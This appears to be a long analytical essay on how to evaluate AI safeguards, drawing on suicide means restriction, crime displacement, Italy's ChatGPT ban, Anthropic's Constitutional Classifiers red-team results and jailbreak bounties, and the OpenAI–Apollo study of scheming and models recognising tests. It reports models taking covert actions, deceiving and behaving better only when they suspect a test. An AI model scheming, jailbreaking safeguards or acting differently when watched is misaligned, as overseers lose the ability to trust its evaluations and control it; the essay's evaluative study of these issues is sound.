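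Lim and colleagues tried to separate displacement from such background changes by comparing 29 restrictions on poisons around the world. They found no significant association between the change in the restricted method and the change in other methods. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they treated a slope of −1 as complete substitution. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their published equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, so its slope is not the share displaced. The slope can be close to zero even with substantial displacement if other methods vary a lot for unrelated reasons, as they did here.

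*Suicide epidemics*, which studied the opposite change, periods when a new gassing method was spreading, also points to limited substitution. Among men in England and Wales from 1919 to 1935, gassing suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 and other suicides fell by 0.9. If background rates were steady, at most about an eighth of the new deaths seem to have replaced deaths by other methods. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, concludes that several kinds of restriction work, although it rates 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

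Displacement can still be considerable when a close substitute is available. Lim and colleagues cite research on bridge barriers in which suicides by jumping fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%. An AI developer that looks only at its own logs would similarly miss any harm that moved elsewhere.

### Displacement in crime prevention

Criminologists study people who plan and adapt, so their evidence is more relevant to deliberate misuse. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or cameras. Of the more than 200 evaluations it started with, 102 had looked for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the places or people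 that a measure protects.

Those 102 evaluations contained about 570 separate checks. Two reviewers recorded whether each was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and found displacement in 26% and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing publishes the breakdown:

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
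| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% is the share of checks in which the reviewers saw signs that any crime had moved, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and that most could not compare the displacement with the gain. In a subsample of 13 studies that could, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the gain. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies in larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

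Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied only because of the checks on place. For every other type, the reviewers saw displacement more often. A person who misuses AI doesn't have to travel to another neighbourhood, so the rows on target and method are the most relevant, but they are based on far fewer checks.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Some people will not switch tools after a refusal, because switching takes effort. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of an acquaintance may give up, and may wrongly assume that every other tool would also refuse. A group that has spent months planning a cyberattack will compare tools, so using the same value of s for both would be misleading.

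The coal gas case is less encouraging for AI than the size of its effect suggests. Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive and that people usually prefer a specific method, so an obstacle can delay them long enough for the crisis to pass, whereas a patient attacker can try again the next day. The change also reached every home on the gas supply, but a safeguard on one company's model doesn't change other models, including open models that people have already downloaded.

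Car exhaust is a closer comparison. When Australia required catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust, only new cars got them. Suicides by exhaust were 36% more frequent ten years after the rule than just before it. The rule didn't necessarily cause the rise, but the safer cars did not prevent it while older ones remained on the road.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

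In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the sudden ban to study how people react when they lose access to an AI system. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared how users' behavior changed in Italy with how it changed in Austria and France over the same days.

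On the first two working days of the ban, the chance that an Italian programmer published a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. This is the roughly 50% drop in output that Kreitmeir and Raschky report in their abstract. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and their releases were not significantly lower on the next three working days.

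Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the block, the simplest being a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Google's index of VPN searches, which runs from 0 to 100%, by 52 points on the first working day and by 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while the number of ordinary Tor users hardly changed.

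They conclude that programmers lost time finding a way around the ban and then recovered. This is plausible, but they had no data linking the programmers to the searches. Some programmers may instead have postponed a release or worked without the chatbot.

*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban and found that productivity among Italian users immediately fell by 8.7%. It also found that VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended, and notes that evasion weakens the measured effect. For example, if a quarter of users had kept full access, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 11.6% among the rest.

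Both studies measured programming work rather than harm. People who used a VPN went back to the same chatbot, so neither study shows how many would have moved to a less restricted one. Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that blocking a website in one country keeps a motivated person from using the model behind it. Customer identity checks would be harder to evade, since a VPN alone does not get past them.

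### When safer use leads to more use

Risk compensation can cancel a gain even if nobody gets around the measure. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a month and 10 of them lead to harm. A new safeguard halves the rate to 5 per million, but people trust the chatbot more and use it three times as much. The number of harmful conversations then rises from 10 to 15 a month.

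A measure that halves the harm per use still reduces total harm if use less than doubles, and one that removes 95% of it still reduces total harm if use grows less than twentyfold.

Only the extra use that the safeguard causes counts as compensation. If use would have tripled anyway, perhaps because the price fell, there would have been 30 harms without the safeguard, and it prevented 15 of them. The company would record the same rise from 10 to 15 harms whether or not the safeguard caused the extra use. People cannot react to a safeguard they do not know about, so a hidden classifier is less likely to encourage careless use than a label stating that an answer has passed a safety check.

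Economists have argued about this effect since Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which examined American rules requiring safer cars. He found the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in. According to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman claimed that more deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians, offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson criticised Peltzman's analysis and cited other research in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

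Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering improvements appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no evidence of an offset. However, *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) estimated an offset large enough to matter, though imprecisely, and reported that the form of the equation strongly affected the result.

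This sensitivity is a reason for caution about all of these estimates. A researcher working from national trends has to model how many people would have died without the rules, and the estimated offset depends on that model. On balance, these studies support a partial offset on ordinary roads more than a complete one.

Motor racing may be different, because racing drivers gain far more from a little extra speed than commuters do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

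### Developers who compete

AI developers also compete on performance. The political scientists Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Eoghan Stafford, modeled how this competition could affect the benefits of safety research. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model for a general audience.

In the model, each developer trades safety against performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it have more of one without giving up any of the other. Suppose a system with a performance of 10 used to carry a 4% risk of disaster and now carries 2%, while a system with a performance of 12 now carries 4%. The developer can keep performance at 10 and halve the risk, or raise performance to 12 to get ahead of its rivals. If every developer raises performance to 12, the systems become more capable and the risk of disaster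 stays at 4%.

Whether the breakthrough lowers the risk depends on how much further developers can raise performance. If further gains are already close to prohibitively expensive, developers will trade little of the added safety for performance, and the risk will fall. In the example, if performance could not go beyond 11, the risk would be 3%, still 1 percentage point lower than before the breakthrough. Developers that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit already, so small safety improvements may reduce risk most among them. With more cautious developers, only large improvements are guaranteed to lower the risk.

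Modeling Cooperation adds that competition usually makes the offset worse, as do a lack of regulation and harms that fall on outsiders. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises the total risk. This happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins the race, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research leads to technology that raises the performance limit, which would bring back some of the compensation.

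In theory, rational developers could cancel the benefit of a safety technique under certain conditions, but the model doesn't show that any developer has done so. The Formula One estimate is some evidence that competitors can behave this way. However, racing drivers risk their own lives, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company.

The possibility that people will react to a safeguard affects which baseline to use. Suppose a developer would release a model with a 2% risk of harm if it had no new safeguard. With the safeguard, it instead releases a more capable model, whose risk is 10% unprotected and 3% protected. The safeguard lowers the new model's risk by 7 percentage points, but the risk is still 1 point higher than that of the model the developer would otherwise have released. Measured against that baseline, the safeguard doesn't reduce risk,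 though a more useful model may be worth the increase.

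## What do attack tests of a safeguard show?

To test a safeguard, people send harmful requests to the protected model and measure the share that get a harmful answer, called the attack success rate. To estimate the safeguard's effect, they send the same requests to the model with the safeguard switched off and compare the two rates. The result applies to those requests, but real attackers may send very different ones.

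Some testers use a fixed list of requests. Others recruit a red team, a group of people who look for ways past the safeguard and often earn money when they succeed. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons, because a person without expertise would need many answers to complete a complex project.

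### Why testers should compare the same model

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to its newest model, which then scores better on a safety test than last year's model. The safeguard may have raised the score, but the new model is probably also more capable, and capability is a confounder because it can raise safety scores by itself.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores tracked capability at the time. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety test. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral norms and 0.81 for a test of whether they avoid common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

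Other safety scores fell as capability rose. The score for sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the answer its user prefers, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The exact correlations may have changed since 2024. Because safety scores can rise or fall with capability, comparing an old model with a new one can make a useless safety method look effective or hide the benefit of a useful one. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing results from a single model with the safeguard on and off.

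### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what a user sends to the model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how they performed against two sets of attacks. In both, the baseline was a model that already had ordinary refusal training.

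| Attempts | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks generated for the test | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 points | 95% |
| Sample of prompts from a human red team | about 14% | 0.5% | about 13.5 points | about 96% |

The relative reductions are nearly the same, but the absolute reduction is six times as large in the first row. Neither row describes the requests an ordinary chatbot receives, and both depend on how Anthropic obtained the attacks.

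The generated attacks all concerned ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This sensibly concentrates the test on dangerous prompts, but it also raises the success rate measured without classifiers. That rate, 86%, is therefore not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed against a model with only refusal training.

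The human prompts have the opposite problem, because people wrote them while attacking an early prototype of the classifiers. They often changed the questions so much that even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. If they had faced a model without classifiers, they could have asked more directly and would probably have succeeded more often. Testing the same prompts with and without the classifiers misses this difference, so it may understate how much the classifiers reduce attackers' success.

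### What counts as a harmful answer

When a test produces thousands of answers, another language model usually decides which ones are harmful. Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a model without safety training and turned them into a checklist of important points for each question. A grading model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer to an attack. An answer to a generated attack counted as harmful if it covered at least a quarter of the topics on the checklist, including at least two harmful ones, and passed two further checks. An answer to the human red team had to reach half the score of an average answer from the model without safety training.

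Both these thresholds and grading mistakes affect the result. Sharma and colleagues found that long answers could score points without being very useful, and they believe that many high-scoring answers were substantially less helpful than those of an unprotected model. An attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model less competent. In later tests by Anthropic, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

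False alarms by the grader matter most when few attacks succeed. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 86% appears as 86.1%, but a true rate of 3.4% appears as about 4.4%. A measured rate of 0.5% could consist entirely of false alarms.

Counting blocked attacks can also overstate protection, because a classifier may stop an answer only after the user has seen harmful text. In a separate check of 10,000 attacks, the classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would have seen harmful text before the block. A language model judged this by comparing the visible text with an unprotected model's answer.

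### The cost in refused requests

Testers also need to measure how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests, because a filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The prototype that the human red team attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The improved version, which had the 4.4% attack success rate, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

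Because attacks are rare, even a filter that wrongly refuses a small share of harmless conversations can refuse many of them for each attack it stops. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are attacks that would succeed without a filter, and the filter stops 95 of them. If it wrongly refuses 0.38% of the harmless conversations, it turns away about 38,000, or 400 for each attack it stops. At 0.05%, it turns away about 5,000, or 53 for each attack. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the attacks would have done.

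### What the human red teams found

A fixed list of attacks can't show what new attacks people will invent when the listed ones fail, so Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own estimates.

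None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the best participant had answers to six across all their reports. Only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

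One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in Anthropic's implementation that let participants see a little more text after a classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but an estimate of the risk from the whole service should include it, because a real attacker could exploit the same error.

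In February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who got past the classifiers on at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past them on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, places this jailbreak in the bug bounty, but the 2025 account clearly attributes it to the public demo.

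In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. A real attacker without expertise would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. On the other hand, a determined group could keep trying for more than a week and would have no reason to report its success.

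Neither programme had a comparison group that attacked the same model without classifiers. So the hours are evidence that the classifiers were hard to get past, but they don't show how much effort the classifiers added.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt, so it understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

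The calculation changes if the same attack always gives the same result. If 4.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating an attack leaves the chance of success at 4.4%, so an attacker who fails has to try a different attack. The table compares three situations that would all produce a 4.4% success rate in an ordinary test.

| Why 4.4% of attempts succeed | Same attack, 20 times | 20 attacks picked at random |
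|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 4.4% of the time | 59% | 59% |
| 2% of attacks always work, the rest 2.45% of the time | 40% | 59% |
| 4.4% of attacks always work, the rest never | 4.4% | 59% |

Testers can tell these situations apart by running each attack many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that many prompts that usually failed still had a small chance of working, so the last row is not accurate as a general description.

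Differences in skill between attackers also matter. If 4.4% of attackers succeed at every attack and everyone else always fails, the share who succeed at least once stays at 4.4% however many different attacks each person tries. Estimating the risk from repeated attempts therefore requires knowing who made each attempt as well as how many succeeded.

### Effort and shared attacks

A persistent attacker continues until something works or they give up, so the time or effort to the first success is often a better measure than the attack success rate. It is also harder to distort. If a red team sends a thousand careless prompts, the success rate falls even though the model is no safer, but the time the team needs to find a working attack hardly changes.

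Time to first success is particularly important for universal jailbreaks because people can share them. Suppose 1,000 people each spend ten hours looking for one, and together they find one per 3,700 hours of work, as in the public demo. If they all keep their discoveries to themselves, about three of them will have a universal jailbreak, so each person's chance of having one is about 0.3%. If anyone who finds one publishes it, that chance rises to 93%, because everyone has a working attack as soon as one person finds it.

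Discovering a single attack changes everyone's risk at once, so the individual risks are no longer separate. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices the attack and blocks it. An average success rate from a test in which participants work alone does not measure this.

Effort is hard to measure because most participants never succeed. Someone who stops after 50 hours without success would have needed more than 50 hours, but nobody knows how many more. Researchers who study survival times call such observations censored. Averaging only the successful participants' times makes a safeguard look easier to defeat than it is for most people, so researchers should also count the hours of everyone who failed.

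### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the system on both attack success and effort. It counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The final version first runs a check that takes little compute and uses the model's internal activity, then sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier.

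| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

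The final version's discovery rate is 73% lower than that of the 2025 design. This reduction is measured against an older safeguard, so it is not comparable with the 95% reduction, which is measured against a model without classifiers.

The evidence for the improvement is also limited, despite the large number of attempts, because it rests on comparing 13 vulnerabilities with one. If the final version were no better than the old design, the red team would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The red-team programmes also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions, and tested the classifiers on different Claude models. They argue that the choice of model makes little difference because the classifiers largely determine the result, but the other changes could have affected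 how hard people tried or how often they succeeded.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one vulnerability, which took the person who found it 30 hours. If a developer reported only the 30 hours, readers might think that a skilled person can break the system in a working week. The total includes the work of everybody who failed, and it suggests that such discoveries are much rarer, at one per 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure is still useful because it shows what one capable person achieved.

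The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of running the system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design on live traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The gain in efficiency is much clearer, because the final version needs only about 3.5% as much additional computing as the older design.

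### When a test finds no successes

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version. A result of zero doesn't mean that the probability is zero, and a calculation known as the rule of three shows how large it could still be. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

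(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If none of the 1,000 attack attempts in a test succeeds, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.3%. If a service received a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 could succeed.

The same rule works for hours if discoveries arrive at a steady rate. With no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the true rate could be as high as about one per 580 hours. The 2025 public demo had one in about 3,700 hours. If the final version were as easy to break as the demo version, 1,736 hours of red-teaming would still find no universal jailbreak about 63% of the time. Finding none is therefore very weak evidence that the final version resists universal jailbreaks better than the demo version did.

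The rule assumes that attempts are independent, but in an attack test they often resemble one another. The red team made about 114 attempts per hour of work, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If a developer writes 100 versions of each of ten kinds of attack, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent attempts. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to about 26%.

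Real attempts are usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations with a formula in which m is the size of each group of similar attempts and ρ is the correlation within a group:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 attempts in groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of attempts is about 92, and the upper limit rises to roughly 3%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, because every attempt had the same result. They have to estimate it from other experiments or choose a more varied set of attacks.

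### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three uses only whether each attempt succeeded. A prompt that fails once may have a success probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion, and the difference matters when a model answers millions of requests. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use these probabilities.

They call the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. If users send n prompts once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

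1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In practice, much of the risk comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how effective the best prompt in a much larger set will be.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many kinds of random quantity, a plot of the logarithm of the share of values above a given level against that level is close to a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to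 the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score in a larger set of prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithm of this chance has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about 3% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 18%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no successes.

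To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances and used small samples to predict the results in larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to succeed, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a fixed shape for the whole distribution.

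A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the factor-of-ten margin must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were extremely small, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms.

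Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other answers with the same content. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many complete answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

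The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. It is therefore better suited to predicting how often many similar users will cause a failure than whether an expert will find a new attack. A developer could estimate a safeguard's effect at scale by forecasting failures with and without it, but would have to allow for the error in both forecasts.

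### Whose attacks does the result describe?

The result of an attack test can depend on who the attackers are. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the 2026 comparison. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

*AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a 2026 paper, argues that a safeguard's strength depends on the relationship between a model, the agents who use it and their environment, so a single verdict of pass or fail is a category error. Each safeguard has an "embedded population assumption", meaning the kind of users and conditions its designers had in mind. According to the paper, current safeguards assume human users, and AI agents that act on someone's behalf violate that assumption.

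The argument is most convincing for safeguards that work by making misuse tedious. A person may give up after 20 refusals, but a program can keep trying all night at little cost. The argument applies less to a block that no available attack can get past, because patience and speed wouldn't help. Attack tests with paid human testers still help show how well a safeguard holds up against people with similar skills, time and tools, as long as the developer says who the testers were.

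The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that, before testing begins, a developer state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then lists the safeguards, including those that control who can use the model and those that keep the protection effective over time. Next, it collects evidence from red teams, fixed lists of attacks and automated attacks, with outsiders either running the tests or checking the results. It also plans regular reassessments, because new attacks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether all of this justifies its original claim.

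These steps make it harder to choose a favourable group of attackers after seeing the results, but they don't set a common standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared tests that measure wrongly refused requests and how easily people can get past a safeguard. It also recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

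Even if two developers follow this advice, their results can differ because one may have hired better attackers. A direct comparison would need the same red team to attack both systems, in random order so that practice on one does not always help with the other. Developers would also have to assume that neither system behaves differently when it detects a test, and would need a separate model of attackers' behaviour to convert the extra hours of effort into harm prevented.

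## Did the training work, or did the model recognise the test?

Some harms come from the model's own behaviour rather than from an attacker. A chatbot may claim to have fixed a bug when it hasn't, or an AI agent may falsify a log to hide a mistake. Developers try to train such behaviour away, then put the model in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does. If the rate falls after training, the model may behave better everywhere, or it may have become better at test recognition (noticing that it is being evaluated) and behave better only then.

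### Two paths from training to behaviour

In a causal graph of this problem, the direct effect is an arrow from training to behaviour. The indirect effect follows two arrows, one from training to test recognition and one from test recognition to behaviour. Testing the model before and after training measures only the total effect.

To define these exactly, let R be the rate of bad behaviour in a set of tests. It depends on whether the model has had the training, and on whether its level of recognition is the old one or the new one:

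total effect = R(trained, new) − R(untrained, old)

direct effect = R(trained, old) − R(untrained, old)

indirect effect = R(trained, new) − R(trained, old)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Ordinary tests can't measure R(trained, old), because the trained model has the new level of recognition. To measure it, researchers have to change recognition while leaving the training's other effects in place.

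Developers also need to know what the training does in real use, where a model rarely has reason to suspect a test. That effect is the difference in behaviour between the trained and untrained models when neither recognises a test.

### The Apollo and OpenAI study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

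OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of rules and reason about it before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, so the models could not pass simply by repeating what they had practised. OpenAI also tested the models on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use.

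| Behaviour | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer, though a few serious failures remained. The reduction in the last row is smaller, as one would expect if the model had recognised the other tests and this had inflated their results. The training could also have worked less well against everyday deception. OpenAI names recognition as one possible reason for the gap, but warns that it measured the chats differently.

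Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the training had at least doubled the model's recognition of tests. Recognition rose even though the team had removed every training example that mentioned being evaluated. Training for capability can also increase it. During one stage of o3's development, before any safety training, the share of runs in which the model remarked on an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

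To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such remarks from the same model's reasoning in other runs. Hobbhahn stressed that the effect was only partial. He suggested that many considerations may influence the models at once, or that a model may still recognise the test after a remark is deleted.

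So there is evidence for both arrows of the indirect path. We can't tell from the edits how much of the thirtyfold fall came through that path, because that also depends on how much the training raised recognition, including recognition the models never mentioned.

### Splitting the fall

Very different explanations fit the fall from 13% to 0.4%. Here are two of them, in which every other number is invented:

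| | Behaviour improves: before | after | Only recognition improves: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests the model recognises | 20% | 60% | 20% | 97.5% |
| Covert actions in those tests | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Covert actions in the other tests | 15% | 1% | 16.25% | 16.25% |
| Covert actions overall | 13% | 0.4% | 13% | 0.4% |

If the model never suspects a test in real use, the training lowers the rate there from 15% to 1% under the first explanation and does nothing under the second.

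If the trained model in the first case still recognised only 20% of the tests, its rate would be 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8%. The direct effect is therefore a fall of 12.2 percentage points, from 13% to 0.8%, and recognition accounts for the remaining 0.4 points. In the second case, the direct effect is zero and recognition accounts for all 12.6 points.

The split depends on the order of the calculation, because recognition makes less difference once the model already behaves well. Someone could instead start with the untrained model and raise its recognition to 60%, which would lower its rate from 13% to 9%. Recognition would then account for 4 points of the drop and better behaviour for 8.6. Neither order is wrong, so researchers should say which one they used.

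For better test recognition alone to explain the fall, the share of tests the model fails to recognise would have to shrink about thirtyfold, meaning it recognised at least 97% of them after training. Doubling recognition from 20% to 40% would lower the rate only from 13% to 9.75%. That is far too little to explain the whole fall, unless the models recognised many more tests than they mentioned or mainly recognised the most tempting ones.

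Any such split relies on several assumptions. The tests must be the same before and after training, which is easy to arrange. Nothing else must influence both recognition and behaviour, but a crude test may be both easy to recognise and unusually tempting. Comparing runs where the model mentions being tested with runs where it doesn't would then confuse the effect of recognition with the effect of temptation. The training also must not change some third thing that affects both recognition and behaviour, which is harder to rule out. A model that has learned to reason carefully about rules may notice more tests and also behave better for other reasons. Finally, whatever researchers do to change recognition must leave everything else unchanged.

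### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Anthropic has altered a model's recognition of tests by changing its internal activity instead of its text. Researchers can find directions in this activity that correspond to ideas, such as "fake or suspicious content", and subtract them while the model is working. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on the model's tests, describes the effect of suppressing several directions related to testing.

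One evaluation used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but it showed signs of recognising the test more than 80% of the time. When researchers suppressed this recognition, it misbehaved in up to 8–9%.

If we take the largest result at face value, 8 or 9 points of the 11-point fall came from the model recognising the test, and only 2 or 3 did not depend on this. Sonnet 4.5 would then misbehave about a quarter less often than Sonnet 4 in similar situations that did not look like tests, although the ordinary test suggests a reduction of 100%.

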